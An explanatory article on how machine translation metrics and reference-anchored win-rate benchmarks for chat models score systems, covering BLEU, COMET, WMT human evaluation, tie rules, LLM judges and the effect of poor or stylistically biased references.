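# What the history of machine translation evaluation teaches about scoring AI models against reference answers

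## How is a system scored against a reference?

Machine translation evaluation measures how good a computer's translations are. For more than two decades its standard tool has been the reference, a fixed answer to a test item against which researchers score a system's answer. Most references in translation are human references, meaning that a person wrote them. Professional translators translate a set of test passages, every system under test translates the same passages, and a program or a person then scores the results.

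Developers of general-purpose AI models also use references. They often report how helpful a model is, or how well it follows instructions, as a win rate, which is the share of test items on which a judge, either a person or another language model, prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. Translation researchers have had a long time to learn how scores against references mislead. Their findings may apply to win rates too, but that depends first on what the reference is for.

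### Target, opponent and guide

Most translation metrics, the programs that score a translation's quality, give higher scores to output that is closer to the reference. An exact copy of the reference gets full marks.

A win rate measures how often a judge picks a model's answer as better than the reference answer to the same request, so a model that copies the reference can only tie. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks for chat models, work this way, as does GDPval, a test of professional work. Each is a reference-anchored preference benchmark, and its anchor is the single set of reference answers that every model is compared with.

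A judge can also consult a reference as a guide, as a teacher consults an answer key, without requiring the output to resemble or beat it. The 2025 evaluation task at WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, included versions of the metric TASER with and without a reference. TASER prompts OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to assess translations. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reported that the version with the reference agreed better with people. On a scale where 1 is full agreement, it scored 0.846 for ranking whole systems and 0.549 for single passages, compared with 0.833 and 0.499 for the version without the reference.

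The same flaw in a reference has different effects in the three cases. Suppose a human translator misread a sentence. If the reference is a target, every system that got the sentence right loses points. If it is an opponent, those systems beat it easily. If it is a guide, the effect depends on whether the judge notices the error. A finding about targets can therefore reverse when applied to opponents. A benchmark can also mix the cases, for instance by showing the judge a trusted answer while it compares a model with the anchor.

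### BLEU, step by step

The best-known score that uses a reference as a target is BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced in 2002. It counts the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that an output shares with the reference.

The calculation starts with precision. For single words, pairs, triples and runs of four, BLEU takes the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Taken alone, this would be easy to cheat. If the reference contains the word "the" twice, an output consisting of "the" seven times over has a single-word precision of 7/7. Clipping closes the loophole: an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, which brings the precision down to 2/7. BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four clipped precisions, p₁ to p₄, and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP, since a very short output could otherwise reach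 perfect precision by leaving out everything difficult:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty (BP) is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference. If the output is shorter, BP is e^(1 − r/c), where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the output in words.

Take as reference the seven-word sentence "The committee postponed the vote until Friday", and ignore capitals and punctuation.

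| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The committee postponed the vote until Monday | 6/7 | 5/6 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.81 |
| The committee put off the vote until Friday | 6/8 | 4/7 | 2/6 | 1/5 | 1 | 0.41 |
| The vote until Friday | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 1/1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| The panel delayed voting to Friday | 2/6 | 0/5 | 0/4 | 0/3 | 0.85 | 0 |

The translation with the wrong day scores highest by a wide margin. "Put off" is a good rendering, but because those two words fall in the middle of the sentence, three of its seven word pairs, four of its six triples and four of its five runs of four don't match the reference, and the score falls to half. Even the fragment, which leaves out both the committee and what it did, scores higher than this version. The freest of the correct versions shares no pair of adjacent words with the reference and scores zero.

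BLEU's defenders fairly object to using it on a single sentence. Researchers normally pool the counts over a whole test set before dividing, and the method allows several references per sentence, so both "put off" and "postponed" can match. Pooling helps if paraphrasing lowers all systems' scores about equally, but it doesn't help a system that paraphrases more than its rivals. Extra references cost money, and Lavie and colleagues ran BLEU with only one.

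### Learned metrics and quality estimation

Learned metrics replace the word counts with a neural network that predicts the score a person would give. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) runs the source text, the output and the reference separately through a pretrained multilingual language model and condenses each into one vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small network takes the output and reference vectors, plus the products and differences of the output's vector with each of the other two, and returns a score. Training reduces the squared gap between these scores and human ones. Writing "put off" where the reference has "postponed" should then lower the score only slightly, because the vectors lie close together. MetricX, Google's learned metric, follows the same principle with a larger model. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues,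 2025) adapts the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 3, which reads all the texts in a single input, and trains it on human scores that WMT collected between 2015 and 2023. Some of the training examples included a reference and some did not, so the model can score a translation with or without one.

Quality estimation scores a translation against the source text alone, without a reference. Adapting a reference-based metric to do this can require only small changes. In *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020), the COMET team removed the reference from the input and shrank the network to fit. Quality estimation can't unfairly penalize a paraphrase for differing from a reference, but the score then depends entirely on how well the network interprets the source.

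### WMT and its human scores

WMT began as a workshop in 2006. Each year its organisers release new source texts, research groups submit translations, and annotators score them. In a companion task, metrics score the same translations, and the organisers measure which metrics' scores come closest to the annotators'. Much of what the field knows about how metrics fail comes from this yearly comparison. Outside WMT, human evaluation is rarer than one might expect. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) reviewed 82 papers on translation models from the 2025 conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics and found no human evaluation in 55 of them.

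The human references have typically come from commercial translation agencies. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that different sponsors paid for different language pairs and used different agencies, so the quality of the references could vary from pair to pair. The organisers chose texts originally written in the source language, because translated sources can distort the evaluation.

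WMT has changed how it collects human judgments several times. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) traces the changes from separate scores for accuracy and fluency, to rankings of competing outputs, to Direct Assessment, a single score from 0 to 100. Two newer methods are relevant below.

Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained annotators mark each error with a type and a severity. The usual formula deducts five points for a major error and one for a minor error. Nobody has to decide what a "72" means, but the total penalty grows with the length of the text. A passage with two major errors scores −10, and the same passage printed twice scores −20. MQM also needs specialists, which makes it expensive and, for some languages, impossible.

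Error Span Annotation (ESA) drops the error types. Annotators mark each faulty stretch of text as a major or minor error, then score the whole passage from 0 to 100 while viewing the errors they marked. WMT adopted ESA in 2024. In 2025 it used ESA for 14 of the 16 language pairs in the evaluation task and MQM for the other two.

Every test of a metric treats scores like these as the truth, but they are noisy. In an English–Japanese trial reported in *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), different professional translators scored the same translations using standard ESA, and their scores for a given translation differed by about 16 points on average. Showing several translations of the same text together reduced the disagreement somewhat. In the larger part of the trial, the average gap between annotators fell from 20 points to 17 when they saw three translations at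 a time, and the time per passage fell from 78 seconds to 54. A strong translation slightly lowered the scores of the others on the screen. WMT (2026) chose this contrastive form of ESA, with three outputs shown together, for its 2026 evaluation task.

### Win rates and ties

Contrastive ESA still gives each translation a score of its own. A win rate records only which of two answers the judge preferred. If a test has n items, and the model's answer wins on W of them and ties with the anchor's on T, then

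win rate = (W + k × T) / n

where k is the credit for a tie. Three choices are in use. With k = 0 only wins count, with k = ½ a tie is half a win, and with k = 1 the rate is wins plus ties.

Suppose a judge compares a model with an anchor on 100 items and records 40 wins, 20 ties and 40 losses. The two are level, but the model's win rate is 40 per cent if only wins count, 50 per cent if a tie counts as half a win, and 60 per cent if a tie counts as a win. Only the half-credit rule guarantees that 50 per cent means parity. Counting only wins is a stricter test because it measures how often the model is clearly better. Counting wins plus ties measures how often the model is at least as good, which may be what a buyer wants to know, but the 60 per cent doesn't mean the model is ahead of the anchor. The choice of rule also affects how sensitive the score is to the judge's habits. If the judge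 starts calling more ties, drawn equally from wins and losses, the wins-only rate falls, the wins-plus-ties rate rises and the half-credit rate stays the same, even though the model hasn't changed.

A win rate also discards the margin, since a narrow win and a large one count the same. It can be interpreted only relative to the anchor, so a win rate of 70 per cent may be a poor result if the anchor is weak. By contrast, in the guidelines that Zouhar and colleagues gave their annotators, a score between 65 and 80 means a good translation that needs light proofreading, whichever other systems took part. A single anchor does treat models equally, because they are all compared with the same answers. Zouhar and colleagues point out that when models are compared with different opponents, some may face only the strongest, and the organisers then need a statistical model to correct for this.

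### Measuring agreement with people

Researchers test whether a metric or an automatic judge can replace human evaluators by comparing its judgments with theirs. At the segment level, they compare scores for single passages. At the system level, they combine each system's scores over the whole test set, then compare the resulting rankings.

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. It depends on the size of the differences between scores, so outliers can distort it. One very bad system, far below the rest in both sets of scores, can raise the correlation close to 1 even if the metric ranks all the good systems in the wrong order.

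Kendall's tau ignores size and looks only at order. It takes pairs of translations, counts those that the metric and the annotators put in the same order (concordant) and those on which they differ (discordant), and computes

tau = (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant)

Tau ranges from −1, when the metric reverses the human ranking, to 1, when the two rankings are identical. WMT's 2019 version counted ties in the metric's scores as discordant and left out pairs whose human scores differed by 25 points or less. On the remaining, fairly clear-cut pairs for English to German, Rei and colleagues measured a tau of 0.248 for BLEU and 0.427 for the best version of COMET. This means BLEU ranked about 62 per cent of the pairs in the same order as the human scores, and COMET about 71 per cent.

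Pairwise accuracy is that percentage, and WMT has mostly used it for whole systems. Kocmi and colleagues, for example, compared ESA with an earlier round of MQM on 13 sets of translations, and the two methods agreed on 74 of the 78 pairs, or 94.9 per cent. Since 2024 WMT has preferred a "soft" variant that also accounts for how statistically certain each difference is, so a metric is penalised only slightly for misordering two systems that people could barely tell apart.

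The level of comparison can change which metric looks best. At WMT in 2025, GPT-4.1, judging without a reference, scored 0.849 at the system level, ahead of 0.789 for chrF, a simple metric similar to BLEU that counts runs of characters. On single passages, chrF led with 0.554 to GPT-4.1's 0.489. (WMT uses a different measure at each level, so scores can't be compared across levels.) A judge can be unreliable on individual items and still rank systems well, because random mistakes largely cancel over a long test. A consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers, does not cancel.

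## Whose answers do preference benchmarks compare models with?

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. They measured success by a win rate, which was how often people preferred a model's summary to the one the poster had written. Later alignment papers also reported win rates, but language models first replaced the human judges and then also wrote the answers used for comparison. Each change altered what a 50 per cent win rate means.

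### Reddit posters as the anchor

Reddit users sometimes add a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") to a long post, summing it up in a sentence or two. The team compared models' summaries with these. WMT's references come from paid translators, but nobody commissions or checks a TL;DR. The team filtered about 3 million posts down to 123,169, keeping only those with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (words or parts of words). They noted that summaries under 16 tokens were usually poor. About two thirds of the remaining posts were about relationships.

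"Supervised" models were trained to reproduce the TL;DRs. Some of these models were then trained further on human feedback. Labellers compared pairs of summaries, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the summarising model learned to raise the predicted score. In testing, hired labellers compared summaries from both kinds of model with the TL;DRs. Without seeing the post, they first wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. They then rated, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better than the other.

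The feedback model with 1.3 billion parameters won 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a supervised model ten times its size. A feedback model with 6.7 billion parameters did even better. Its summaries were longer than the posters', and correcting for length lowered its win rate by about 5 points, to about 65 per cent.

Labellers also rated summaries one at a time for overall quality, from 1 to 7. They gave the top mark to 23 per cent of the posters' summaries, 45 per cent of those from the larger feedback model and 20 per cent of those from a supervised model of the same size (6.7 billion parameters). The feedback model was therefore beating reference summaries that labellers usually rated below the top mark. This is good evidence that feedback training improves summaries and that readers prefer the model's summaries to the posters'. It can't show that the model writes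 better summaries than a careful professional writer, because no such writer took part.

The usual alternative to Reddit, the CNN/DailyMail dataset of news articles, had worse reference summaries. They are the bullet-point "highlights" from the news sites, and labellers gave them an average of 5.54 out of 7, compared with 6.23 for the first three sentences of the article. Much of that gap came from length, but after an adjustment for it the opening sentences still scored slightly higher, at 5.68. Stiennon and colleagues suspected a mistake and looked at the 20 comparisons, out of 143, in which the highlights had lost by three points or more. In 13 of them the highlights left out a key point, often because they were written for readers who had seen the headline, which the dataset omits. In 10 they contained information that wasn't in the article. The researchers concluded that using the highlights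 as reference summaries was potentially problematic.

"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" also reports a pattern familiar from translation. ROUGE, which scores a summary by its overlap with a reference, much as BLEU scores a translation, agreed with labellers about 57 per cent of the time when both summaries came from supervised models. For pairs from the feedback model, agreement fell to about 50 per cent, no better than chance. Measuring overlap with the reference TL;DRs no longer helped to tell one good summary from another, although people could still compare each summary with them directly.

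One clear advantage of a fixed anchor was that it could reveal drift in the labellers' standards. Most batches of work included comparisons between a supervised model and the TL;DRs. A change in the model's win rate would have been a sign of drift, but the rate stayed roughly constant.

### GPT-4 takes over the judging

By 2022 researchers were treating a model as equal to people if evaluators preferred its answers to human ones half the time. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), human evaluators preferred the summaries from a new training method to human ones 51.0 per cent of the time, plus or minus 5.0 points, and the researchers called the two "on par". They described a simpler method, which scored 44.0 per cent, plus or minus 5.0 points, as worse than the human summaries. The two ranges overlap, so the evidence that one method matched human performance and the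 other fell short was weak.

A year later, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, with no separate reward model. They tested it on the Reddit task, again comparing the model's summaries with the posters' own, but with GPT-4 as the judge. DPO's summaries won about 61 per cent of the time, and those from PPO, the reinforcement-learning method that the OpenAI team had used, won about 57 per cent. DPO's figure matches the 61 per cent of 2020 only by coincidence, and the two can't be compared because the judge and the underlying model were both different.

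Rafailov and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgements against people's by having both compare DPO's summaries with the best ones from PPO. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 47 per cent of the time when the prompt asked only which summary better covered the important information, and 54 per cent when it also asked which was more concise. The change of wording moved DPO from behind PPO to ahead of it. People preferred DPO's summaries 58 per cent of the time. With the second prompt, which the researchers used for their main results, GPT-4 agreed with people on 67 per cent of single comparisons, slightly more often than people agreed with each other (65 per cent). This is reasonable support for using GPT-4 as a substitute for human judges, but both summaries in every pair came from models, while the headline result compares model text with human text. The check wouldn't have revealed a general preference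 for model-written text in GPT-4, if it has one.

For dialogue, the comparison answers came from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. Each conversation in it ends with two responses written by a language model and a label for the one people preferred, which served as the comparison answer. A model that wins half the time therefore does as well as the better of two machine-written answers.

The paper also tested the Reddit-trained models on CNN/DailyMail, where DPO won 36 per cent of comparisons with the highlights and PPO won 26 per cent. A results table labels these highlights "ground truth", although the OpenAI team had found three years earlier that readers preferred the opening of the article to them. Rafailov and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether DPO was better than PPO, and flawed reference summaries do less harm to that comparison, provided their flaws don't favour one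 method. DPO's 36 per cent would be hard to interpret as a measure of how close its summaries were to good human ones.

### Models supply the anchor

Requests to a chatbot don't come with a human answer attached, and human judgment is expensive. For the AlpacaEval benchmark, a thousand comparisons cost $300 with crowdworkers and $13.60 with GPT-4. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used neither human reference answers nor human judges. Their test has 805 instructions: 252 from the Self-Instruct test set, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80 from Vicuna. For privacy reasons, they couldn't release the requests people had sent to their public demo, so they assembled this mixture to resemble them.

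AlpacaFarm's anchor was Davinci003, an OpenAI model. The researchers chose it because it was well studied and performed about as well as the models they were training. This fits the later finding of Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, that mid-ranking models make the best anchors. The judges were 13 "simulated annotators", built from several language models and prompts to imitate the differences between people. PPO raised a model's win rate against Davinci003 from 44 to 55 per cent, which means that the model overtook one commercial model of the time.

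AlpacaEval turned this test into a public leaderboard. Its first version kept the same anchor model, now called text-davinci-003, but used longer answers from it and a single GPT-4 judge with a new prompt. The leaderboard lists an AlpacaFarm model, trained with PPO on human preferences, at only 41.2 per cent. This may not be the exact model that earlier scored 55 per cent, but the changes to the test mean the two figures aren't directly comparable anyway.

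The first anchor soon became too easy to beat. GPT-4 beat it 95.3 per cent of the time, so a better model could improve on that by winning the equivalent of only about 38 more instructions. For version 2, the developers switched to GPT-4 Turbo as anchor and judge. GPT-4 had not become worse, but it scored only 23.6 per cent on the new leaderboard. Part of the fall may come from the new judge.

Version 2 also changed the arithmetic. The judge no longer gives a plain verdict. The software instead reads off the probability f that the judge assigns to preferring the model's answer, and averages it over the n instructions:

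win rate = 100 × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ) / n

Suppose the judge leans slightly towards the model every time, with f = 0.6. Counting wins would give the model 100 per cent, but this formula gives it 60. Narrow wins therefore count for less than clear ones, and only identical answers need a tie rule (each side gets half). *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), which added a correction for answer length, points out that the anchor scores exactly 50 per cent against itself and that swapping model and anchor turns a score of x into 100 − x. The paper also calls AlpacaEval "reference-free", because the benchmark doesn't require a target answer that others should resemble. AlpacaEval's documentation, however, calls the anchor the "reference model", using "reference" to mean an opponent rather than a target.

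### Arena-Hard and its changing anchors

Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better answer. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) began with 200,000 of these prompts and sorted them into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then counted how many of seven qualities each prompt had, such as specificity and a need for specialist knowledge. The researchers discarded prompts with fewer than six and drew 500 from the rest, two from each of 250 topics.

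Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark from the organisation Arena, compared each model's answers with those of GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4 that Arena described as a "strong baseline model". A judge such as GPT-4 Turbo wrote its own answer first, then gave one of five verdicts, ranging from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with a tie in the middle. It judged each pair in both orders, which made 1,000 verdicts per model. Newer models soon surpassed this baseline too. In the results for 72 models collected in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, has the highest average, 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1.

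Version 2.0 has 500 new hard prompts, mostly in coding and mathematics, and 250 creative writing prompts. Each part has its own anchor. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists OpenAI's o3-mini at exactly 50.0 on the hard prompts and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at exactly 50.0 on creative writing. The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 51.1 on the hard prompts and 75.7 on creative writing. Those two scores alone can't show whether Gemini 2.5 Flash is much better at stories than at code, or whether Gemini 2.0 Flash is a weaker writer than o3-mini is a programmer.

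Arena-Hard's official score also weights preferences by their strength. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) explains that a strong preference counts as three wins, a slight one as one win and a tie as half a win. A model that wins 10 comparisons strongly and loses 30 narrowly would score 25 per cent on a plain count, but 50 per cent on the weighted count, which gives it 30 wins and 30 losses. Some researchers, including Don-Yehiya and colleagues, leave the weights out, so two papers can report Arena-Hard win rates that measure different things.

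| Test | Who wrote the anchor | Judge | Ties | What 50% means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit | The posters | Hired labellers | Labellers could express indifference | Level with the posters' summaries |
| Rafailov and colleagues, Reddit | The posters | GPT-4 | No rule in the main text | Level with the posters, in GPT-4's judgment |
| Rafailov and colleagues, dialogue | A language model; people picked the better of two responses | GPT-4 | No rule in the main text | Level with the better of two machine answers |
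| AlpacaFarm | Davinci003 | 13 simulated annotators | Judge picks one answer | Level with Davinci003 |
| AlpacaEval 1 | text-davinci-003, longer answers | GPT-4 | Half each if answers are identical | Level with text-davinci-003 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Average of probabilities; half each if identical | Level with GPT-4 Turbo, in its own judgment |
| Arena-Hard, first version | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini 1.5 Pro | Middle of five verdicts | Level with GPT-4-0314 |
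| Arena-Hard 2.0 | o3-mini (hard prompts), Gemini 2.0 Flash (creative writing) | Gemini 2.5, or GPT-4.1 as an alternative | Half a win; a strong preference counts as three wins | Level with the anchor on weighted wins |

The developers of these benchmarks have evidence that the scores track human opinion on the order of models. They compare their leaderboards with Chatbot Arena's using Spearman correlation, which, like Kendall's tau, depends only on rank. Length-controlled AlpacaEval reached 0.98 in its developers' own test. In a different test on 20 leading models, Li and colleagues measured 0.93 for Arena-Hard and 0.92 for length-controlled AlpacaEval. In the terms used for translation metrics, this is system-level agreement, and it supports a claim that model A is better than model B. The correlation would be the same if every score on the leaderboard rose by ten points, so it can't show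 that people would judge a model at 50 per cent to be as good as the anchor, let alone as good as a person.

### Human answers return

*HREF* (2024) brings back human writing as a guide for the judge, which can consult a person's response while it compares the responses of models. The benchmark has 4,258 human-written instructions in 11 categories. Access to the human responses raised the judge's agreement with human judges by up to 3.2 per cent, a modest gain. TASER, the translation metric, also improved when it could see a reference. HREF still scores a model by its wins over another model. Part of the test set stays hidden so that developers can't train on it.

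MT-Bench, an older test of 80 two-turn tasks, can use references in a similar way. *RLBFF* (2025), which trains models on a mix of human feedback and checkable criteria, gave the judge human-verified answers to the coding and mathematics questions. GDPval again compares models with humans, but it uses work by experienced professionals, a much more demanding standard than what a Reddit poster wrote.

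### What researchers use the scores for now

Papers on DPO and related methods have mostly adopted model-written anchors too. *RainbowPO* (2024), which combines several improvements to DPO, uses AlpacaEval 2. *SP^2DPO* (2026), another variant, reports an Arena-Hard win rate that counts ties as half a win. *RLBFF* uses Arena-Hard 2.0, as does *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges*, which tested models trained with reasoning models as judges. All four papers use the score as evidence about a training method, and the anchor gives competing models a common point of comparison.

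AlpacaEval's developers recommend it as a quick, cheap check during model development. They advise against using it to decide whether to release a model, partly because its instructions may not represent advanced uses and partly because it doesn't measure the risks a model could pose. An alignment claim based on its win rate is therefore a claim about how much a judge likes the model's answers, which may or may not accompany safe behaviour.

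The choice of judge can affect even the rankings of models. *RLBFF* used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge for Arena-Hard instead of GPT-4.1, because GPT-4.1 had put seven OpenAI models at the top. GPT-4.1 had also rated Gemini 2.5 Pro only slightly above GPT-4.1 mini, although Chatbot Arena users ranked the two 1st and 34th in September 2025. Switching to Gemini doesn't rule out bias, since it may also favor its own developer's models.

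In October 2026 Yorke used GPT-4.1 to compare GPT-4.1 mini's answers to the 500 hard prompts with o3-mini's, and ran the comparison three times on the same answers with nothing changed. On average, 21.2 per cent of the prompts changed outcome (win, tie or loss) from one run to another. The changes mostly cancelled out, so the overall score moved by only about a point. But several models on the leaderboard were within two points of each other, and under Arena-Hard's own scoring the three runs placed GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28.

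## What do poor references do to the scores?

Arena-Hard scores vary from run to run because the judge is inconsistent. A poor reference, by contrast, affects every comparison in the same way, so running the test again doesn't help. The reference may contain mistakes, such as a misread sentence or a wrong name, or it may be accurate but written in a style that suits some systems better than others. Translation researchers have studied both problems, usually by changing the reference while keeping the translations and human scores fixed, then measuring how much a metric's agreement with the human scores changes.

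### Translationese

Translators tend to simplify and to work through a sentence phrase by phrase, keeping the order of the original and choosing words close to it. The resulting style, translationese, can be accurate. But when a reference is written in it, a system that translates the same way will share more words with the reference than a system that writes naturally, and so will score higher on metrics such as BLEU.

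Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, tested whether a different style of reference would give better results. They took 22 systems that had translated English news into German for WMT 2019, along with WMT's human scores for each system. They bought a second ordinary translation of the test set. The ten translators weren't allowed to use machine translation, and their software blocked copying and pasting.

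Other linguists then paraphrased both translations. A trial on 100 sentences produced only small changes, so the researchers told the linguists to change as much as they could without altering the meaning. The linguists noted the key ideas, wrote a new version without looking at the old one, and reworked any phrases that were still too similar. In one headline, the bells of St. Martin's fall silent as churches in Harlem struggle. The ordinary German translation keeps that order, but one paraphrase starts with the churches' problems and ends with the bells.

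| Reference | Human rating of its accuracy (0–100) | Kendall's tau between BLEU and the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's own | 85.3 | 0.72 |
| Second ordinary translation | 86.7 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrase of WMT's own | 81.8 | 0.79 |
| Paraphrase of the second | 80.8 | 0.77 |
| Best-rated of the four for each sentence | 95.3 | 0.79 |
| Both ordinary translations together | – | 0.75 |
| All four together | – | 0.75 |

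Raters gave the paraphrases the lowest marks for accuracy, perhaps partly because a translation is harder to check when its structure differs from the source. Yet BLEU ranked systems better with either paraphrase than with either ordinary translation. On systems from 2018, paraphrasing WMT's reference raised BLEU's tau from 0.75 to 0.91.

The rise from 0.72 to 0.79 looks modest because the 22 systems included weak ones that almost any metric can place near the bottom. The change was much larger among the seven systems that people rated highest. With WMT's reference, BLEU ranked Facebook's system sixth of the seven, though people had rated it best. BLEU put 12 of the 21 possible pairs in the same order as people did, reversed 8 and tied one. With the paraphrase, BLEU ranked Facebook's system first and reversed no pairs, although it tied two.

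The matching words help explain this. The runs of four that Facebook's output shared most often with ordinary references included stock phrases such as "he said" and "added that", which match only if the system builds the sentence the same way as the translator. The most frequent matches with the paraphrases were phrases such as "Wheeling, West Virginia" and "7.5 magnitude earthquake". BLEU scores fell from around 44 to around 15 with the paraphrases, but more of the remaining matches carried the meaning of the text.

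Freitag and colleagues also compared three systems that differed in how natural their German was. The first was trained only on human translations. The second also used back-translation, in which developers machine-translate text originally written in German into English and train on the resulting pairs. The third used an extra model to make its output more natural. People scored the three 84.5, 87.8 and 86.1. With WMT's reference, their BLEU scores were 39.4, 37.9 and 34.6, so the system that people liked least came first. With the paraphrase, the scores were 12.5, 12.9 and 12.7, in the same order as the human scores. Those last gaps are tiny, so the evidence that paraphrases rank such systems correctly is weaker than the evidence that ordinary references rank them wrongly. Even the reference set that combined the best-rated version of each sentence put the three in the wrong order. Freitag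 and colleagues asked whether researchers had abandoned methods that in fact improved translation.

Collecting more references is not an easy remedy, because BLEU gives credit for an n-gram that occurs in any of them, and two ordinary translations tend to share the same patterns. Using both gave a tau of 0.75, slightly lower than the 0.76 of the better one alone. Adding the paraphrases changed little, because most of the n-grams they matched also appeared in the ordinary translations. Removing the bias required replacing the ordinary translations with the paraphrases.

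### A smaller effect in 2020

WMT tried the paraphrases on the next year's English–German systems. In *Results of the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (Mathur, Wei and colleagues, 2020), BLEU's Pearson correlation with the human scores was 0.825 with the main reference, 0.844 with a second ordinary one, 0.830 with a paraphrase and 0.822 with all three together. The paraphrase raised the correlation for some other metrics and lowered it for others. For chrF it rose from 0.862 to 0.883, while for CharacTER, which counts character edits, it fell from 0.868 to 0.835.

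This weakens the case for paraphrasing as a general remedy. It doesn't overturn the earlier result, because the comparison covered only 11 systems and used Pearson correlation instead of tau. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 on so few systems are weak evidence either way.

The reference mattered more when Mathur and colleagues added a human translation to the list of systems. With the main reference, BLEU's correlation was only 0.458, because people rated the human translation highly but its wording differed from the reference. With the paraphrase, the correlation rose to 0.868. In the call for WMT's metrics task, the organisers had also told participants that both of WMT's ordinary references scored higher against the paraphrase than every machine system did. But when Mathur and colleagues added the other human translation instead, the paraphrase barely changed the correlation (from 0.672 to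 0.665). The linguists had based their paraphrase on that translation, which may have given the translation an unfair advantage.

The results from the two years are compatible if a reference's style matters mainly when the competing systems differ in style. If every system writes translationese, a translationese reference gives none of them an advantage.

### Better references or more of them?

A reference can also be too free for a metric to use well. *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (Zouhar and Bojar, 2024) compared four Czech translations of the same English news. Two came from ordinary agencies, one from a better agency, and one from academics in translation studies who aimed for the best translation possible. From the cheapest translation to the most expensive, the metrics' agreement with people on single passages, measured by tau and averaged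 over six metrics, was 0.129, 0.141, 0.154 and 0.147.

The academics' version cost the most but came second. They often restructured sentences, partly to avoid translationese and partly because Czech uses word order to separate new information from old. The restructuring made it harder for metrics to match the systems' more literal output to the reference.

The German paraphrases had helped by being less literal, so the two results seem to conflict. The level of comparison may explain the difference. Whether an output matches a freely worded reference is partly luck on a single passage, but much of that luck averages out when a metric ranks whole systems over 2,000 sentences.

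Zouhar and Bojar also found that more references did help. They scored each output against every reference separately and averaged the scores, whereas Freitag and colleagues had pooled the n-grams. Averaging over the four translations raised tau to 0.166, and most of the gain from adding further versions came within the first seven. Editing helped too, especially where the reference was weak. Professional revision raised tau by 0.025 for the cheapest translation and by 0.002 for the academics' version. The practical advice is to avoid the worst references first, then consider paying for extra ones. This advice comes from a small dataset in one language pair, and the cheapest translation seems to have been largely an edited version of one competing system's output.

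### Learned metrics depend less on wording

Learned metrics such as COMET should suffer less from translationese because they compare meaning as well as wording. Vamvas, Domhan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* by using machine translations as references. They chose only translations in which WMT's annotators had found no errors, so the test was mainly about style. They never scored a system against its own output.

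For single passages, agreement with people fell by an average of 19.7 per cent for chrF, 5.9 per cent for BLEU and 3.2 per cent for COMET. For whole systems, chrF's pairwise accuracy (the share of system pairs placed in the same order as in the human ranking) fell from 74.1 to 61.4 per cent, while COMET's fell only from 69.3 to 68.5 per cent.

COMET differs from chrF in many ways, so the researchers also compared two versions of one metric, Prism. It uses a translation model to estimate how likely the output and the reference are to be paraphrases of each other. One version had extra training on human scores. Its pairwise accuracy fell from 77.1 to 67.9 per cent, while the original's fell from 77.0 to 64.0. The extra training therefore made the metric less dependent on the reference's style, but the drop in accuracy was still large.

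### A faulty set of references

In 2023 WMT received a Chinese–English reference set, produced by a single translator, that had serious errors. In *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task*, Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2023) reported that the references had an average MQM penalty of 4.83 points per passage, compared with 2.10 for the best machine system. They first suspected the annotation, but a second check confirmed that the references contained many errors.

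COMET and CometKiwi are related metrics that learned from the same human scores, but only COMET uses the reference. For ranking whole systems from English to German, where the reference was good, COMET's Pearson correlation with human scores was 0.990 and CometKiwi's was 0.946. COMET was also ahead from Hebrew to English, by 0.940 to 0.860. From Chinese to English, where the reference was poor, CometKiwi was ahead by 0.963 to 0.898. Language pairs differ in other ways, but these results are what one would expect if good references make a metric more accurate and bad ones make it less accurate.

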